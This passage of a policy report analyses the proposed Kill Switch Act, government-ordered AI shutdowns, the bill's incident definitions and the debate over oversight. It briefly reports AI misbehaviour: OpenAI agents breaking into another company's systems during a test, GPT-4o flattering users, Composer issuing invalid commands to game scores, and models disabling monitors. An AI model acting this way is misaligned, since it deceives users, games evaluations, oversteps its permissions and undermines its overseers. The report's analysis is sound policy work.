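The bill might not have covered the two events that its sponsors cite as reasons for it. In a press release, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) cited the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The draft is dated July 13, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the incident, which may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly. People had bypassed Fable's safeguards, but the model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or caused known damage on the scale the bill requires.

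The earlier failures mostly fall further below the line:

| Failure | Would the company and system be covered? | Would it be a covered incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | No; it was new and had earned nothing the year before | No known deaths or damage on that scale |
| Lee Luda, 2020–21 | No; a start-up's new chatbot | The same |
| Bing, 2023 | Almost certainly not; Microsoft had just launched it | The same |
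| GPT-4o, 2025 | Probably | Only if flattery is an unintended "goal" |
| Grok, 2025 | Unclear | Doubtful; it was following xAI's own faulty instructions |
| Facebook's ranking failure, 2021–22 | Doubtful; it would depend on the recommender's computing cost | No known deaths or damage on that scale |

Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million would have passed the damage test easily, but its router was an ordinary program.

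Deaths are hard to count when a chatbot only makes them more likely. As with the hospital cases in the earlier example, ten extra deaths among millions of users could go unnoticed within the normal variation in death rates. Officials would have to trace each death to a particular conversation, and the company would hold most of the records.

The unintended-goal test has the opposite problem. OpenAI did not intend GPT-4o to seek approval by flattering people, and Cursor did not intend Composer to issue invalid commands to avoid bad scores. On a broad reading, both companies would have had to report an incident, as would any developer whose model found a shortcut in training and kept using it after deployment. A narrow reading would cover only dramatic cases, such as a model that disables its own monitor. The bill gives examples of that sort but does not limit the term to them, and it does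 not expressly let the agency refine the definition. A company in doubt would probably report too much, and an official who wanted to stop a particular system could choose the broad reading.

Most of the five chatbot makers acted before a 15-day report would have been due, so government orders are more useful against faults that last for months because the company can't find the cause or has little reason to look. Facebook's ranking failure lasted about five months, but the bill's list doesn't cover a feed that shows people somewhat more false stories than it should.

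### What happens to the bill now

In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on January 3, 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, it expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it under a new number and start over in committee.

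Lieu's position will be stronger by then, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus and will control the chamber. On December 1 he said he expected more hearings and votes on AI (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). He also plans a separate bill on safety, testing and disclosure, with federal standards that states could strengthen.

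That puts him at odds with part of another bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. Trahan's revised outline, published on November 19, would keep state laws that protect people better. The dispute affects shut-offs because officials can hardly order one for a fault that nobody has to report to them.

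### Should officials have this power?

One argument for letting a government order a shut-off is that a shutdown costs the company revenue, while users bear much of the harm if the system keeps running. If Sacks's account is accurate, the government asked Anthropic to fix or pull Fable and the company refused, and without some legal power the matter would have ended there. Anthropic itself accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

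Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed means of shutdown, but that support does not settle who should use it. Klaassen and Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would pull the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act names the Secretary of Homeland Security as the person who would pull it. When a shutdown would be justified under the Act depends largely on what counts as an unintended goal.

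Officials may also know less than they need to. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the bureau had not sent the Anthropic order to other departments for review and did not have to. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says researchers at that centre agree that the old and new safeguards are both extraordinarily strong. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

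Outsiders also cannot rule out a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. This doesn't prove that the security concern was a pretext, but the department had published no standard for comparing its treatment of Anthropic with its treatment of a company it favored. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies.

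A government order can disrupt more people than officials intend. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that firms with no foreign staff could also lose service, particularly if their software automatically used the newest model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. CEPA, a think tank, argued that an order meant to stop attackers had hurt defenders. The Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the rules, but would not expressly require them to do so when they issue an order.

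Much of this damage comes from the lack of milder remedies. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States has neither a standard process for judging a model's security risks nor proportionate remedies for the risks it finds. Officials who can only order a shut-off may hesitate to do so for a moderate fault, or may order one when disabling a single feature would be enough.

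What officials may order could depend on the strength of the evidence as well as on severity. With credible evidence of a fault, they could order a freeze or disable one feature for a few days. To suspend the whole service, they would have to name the incident, give the company their evidence and let an independent reviewer see it within, say, 72 hours. If orders expired unless renewed, officials would have to act to keep them in force, whereas under the bill an appeal fails if the Secretary ignores it.

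An order against a live-learning system must also specify what has to stop. Lutnick's letter named two models, which was enough because Anthropic had released them as fixed products. If a company retrained its model every five hours, the version that alarmed officials would be replaced within hours, and the new version might have the same fault. The order would therefore have to cover later versions trained from the faulty one, along with the user data and stored memories the company could use to recreate it.
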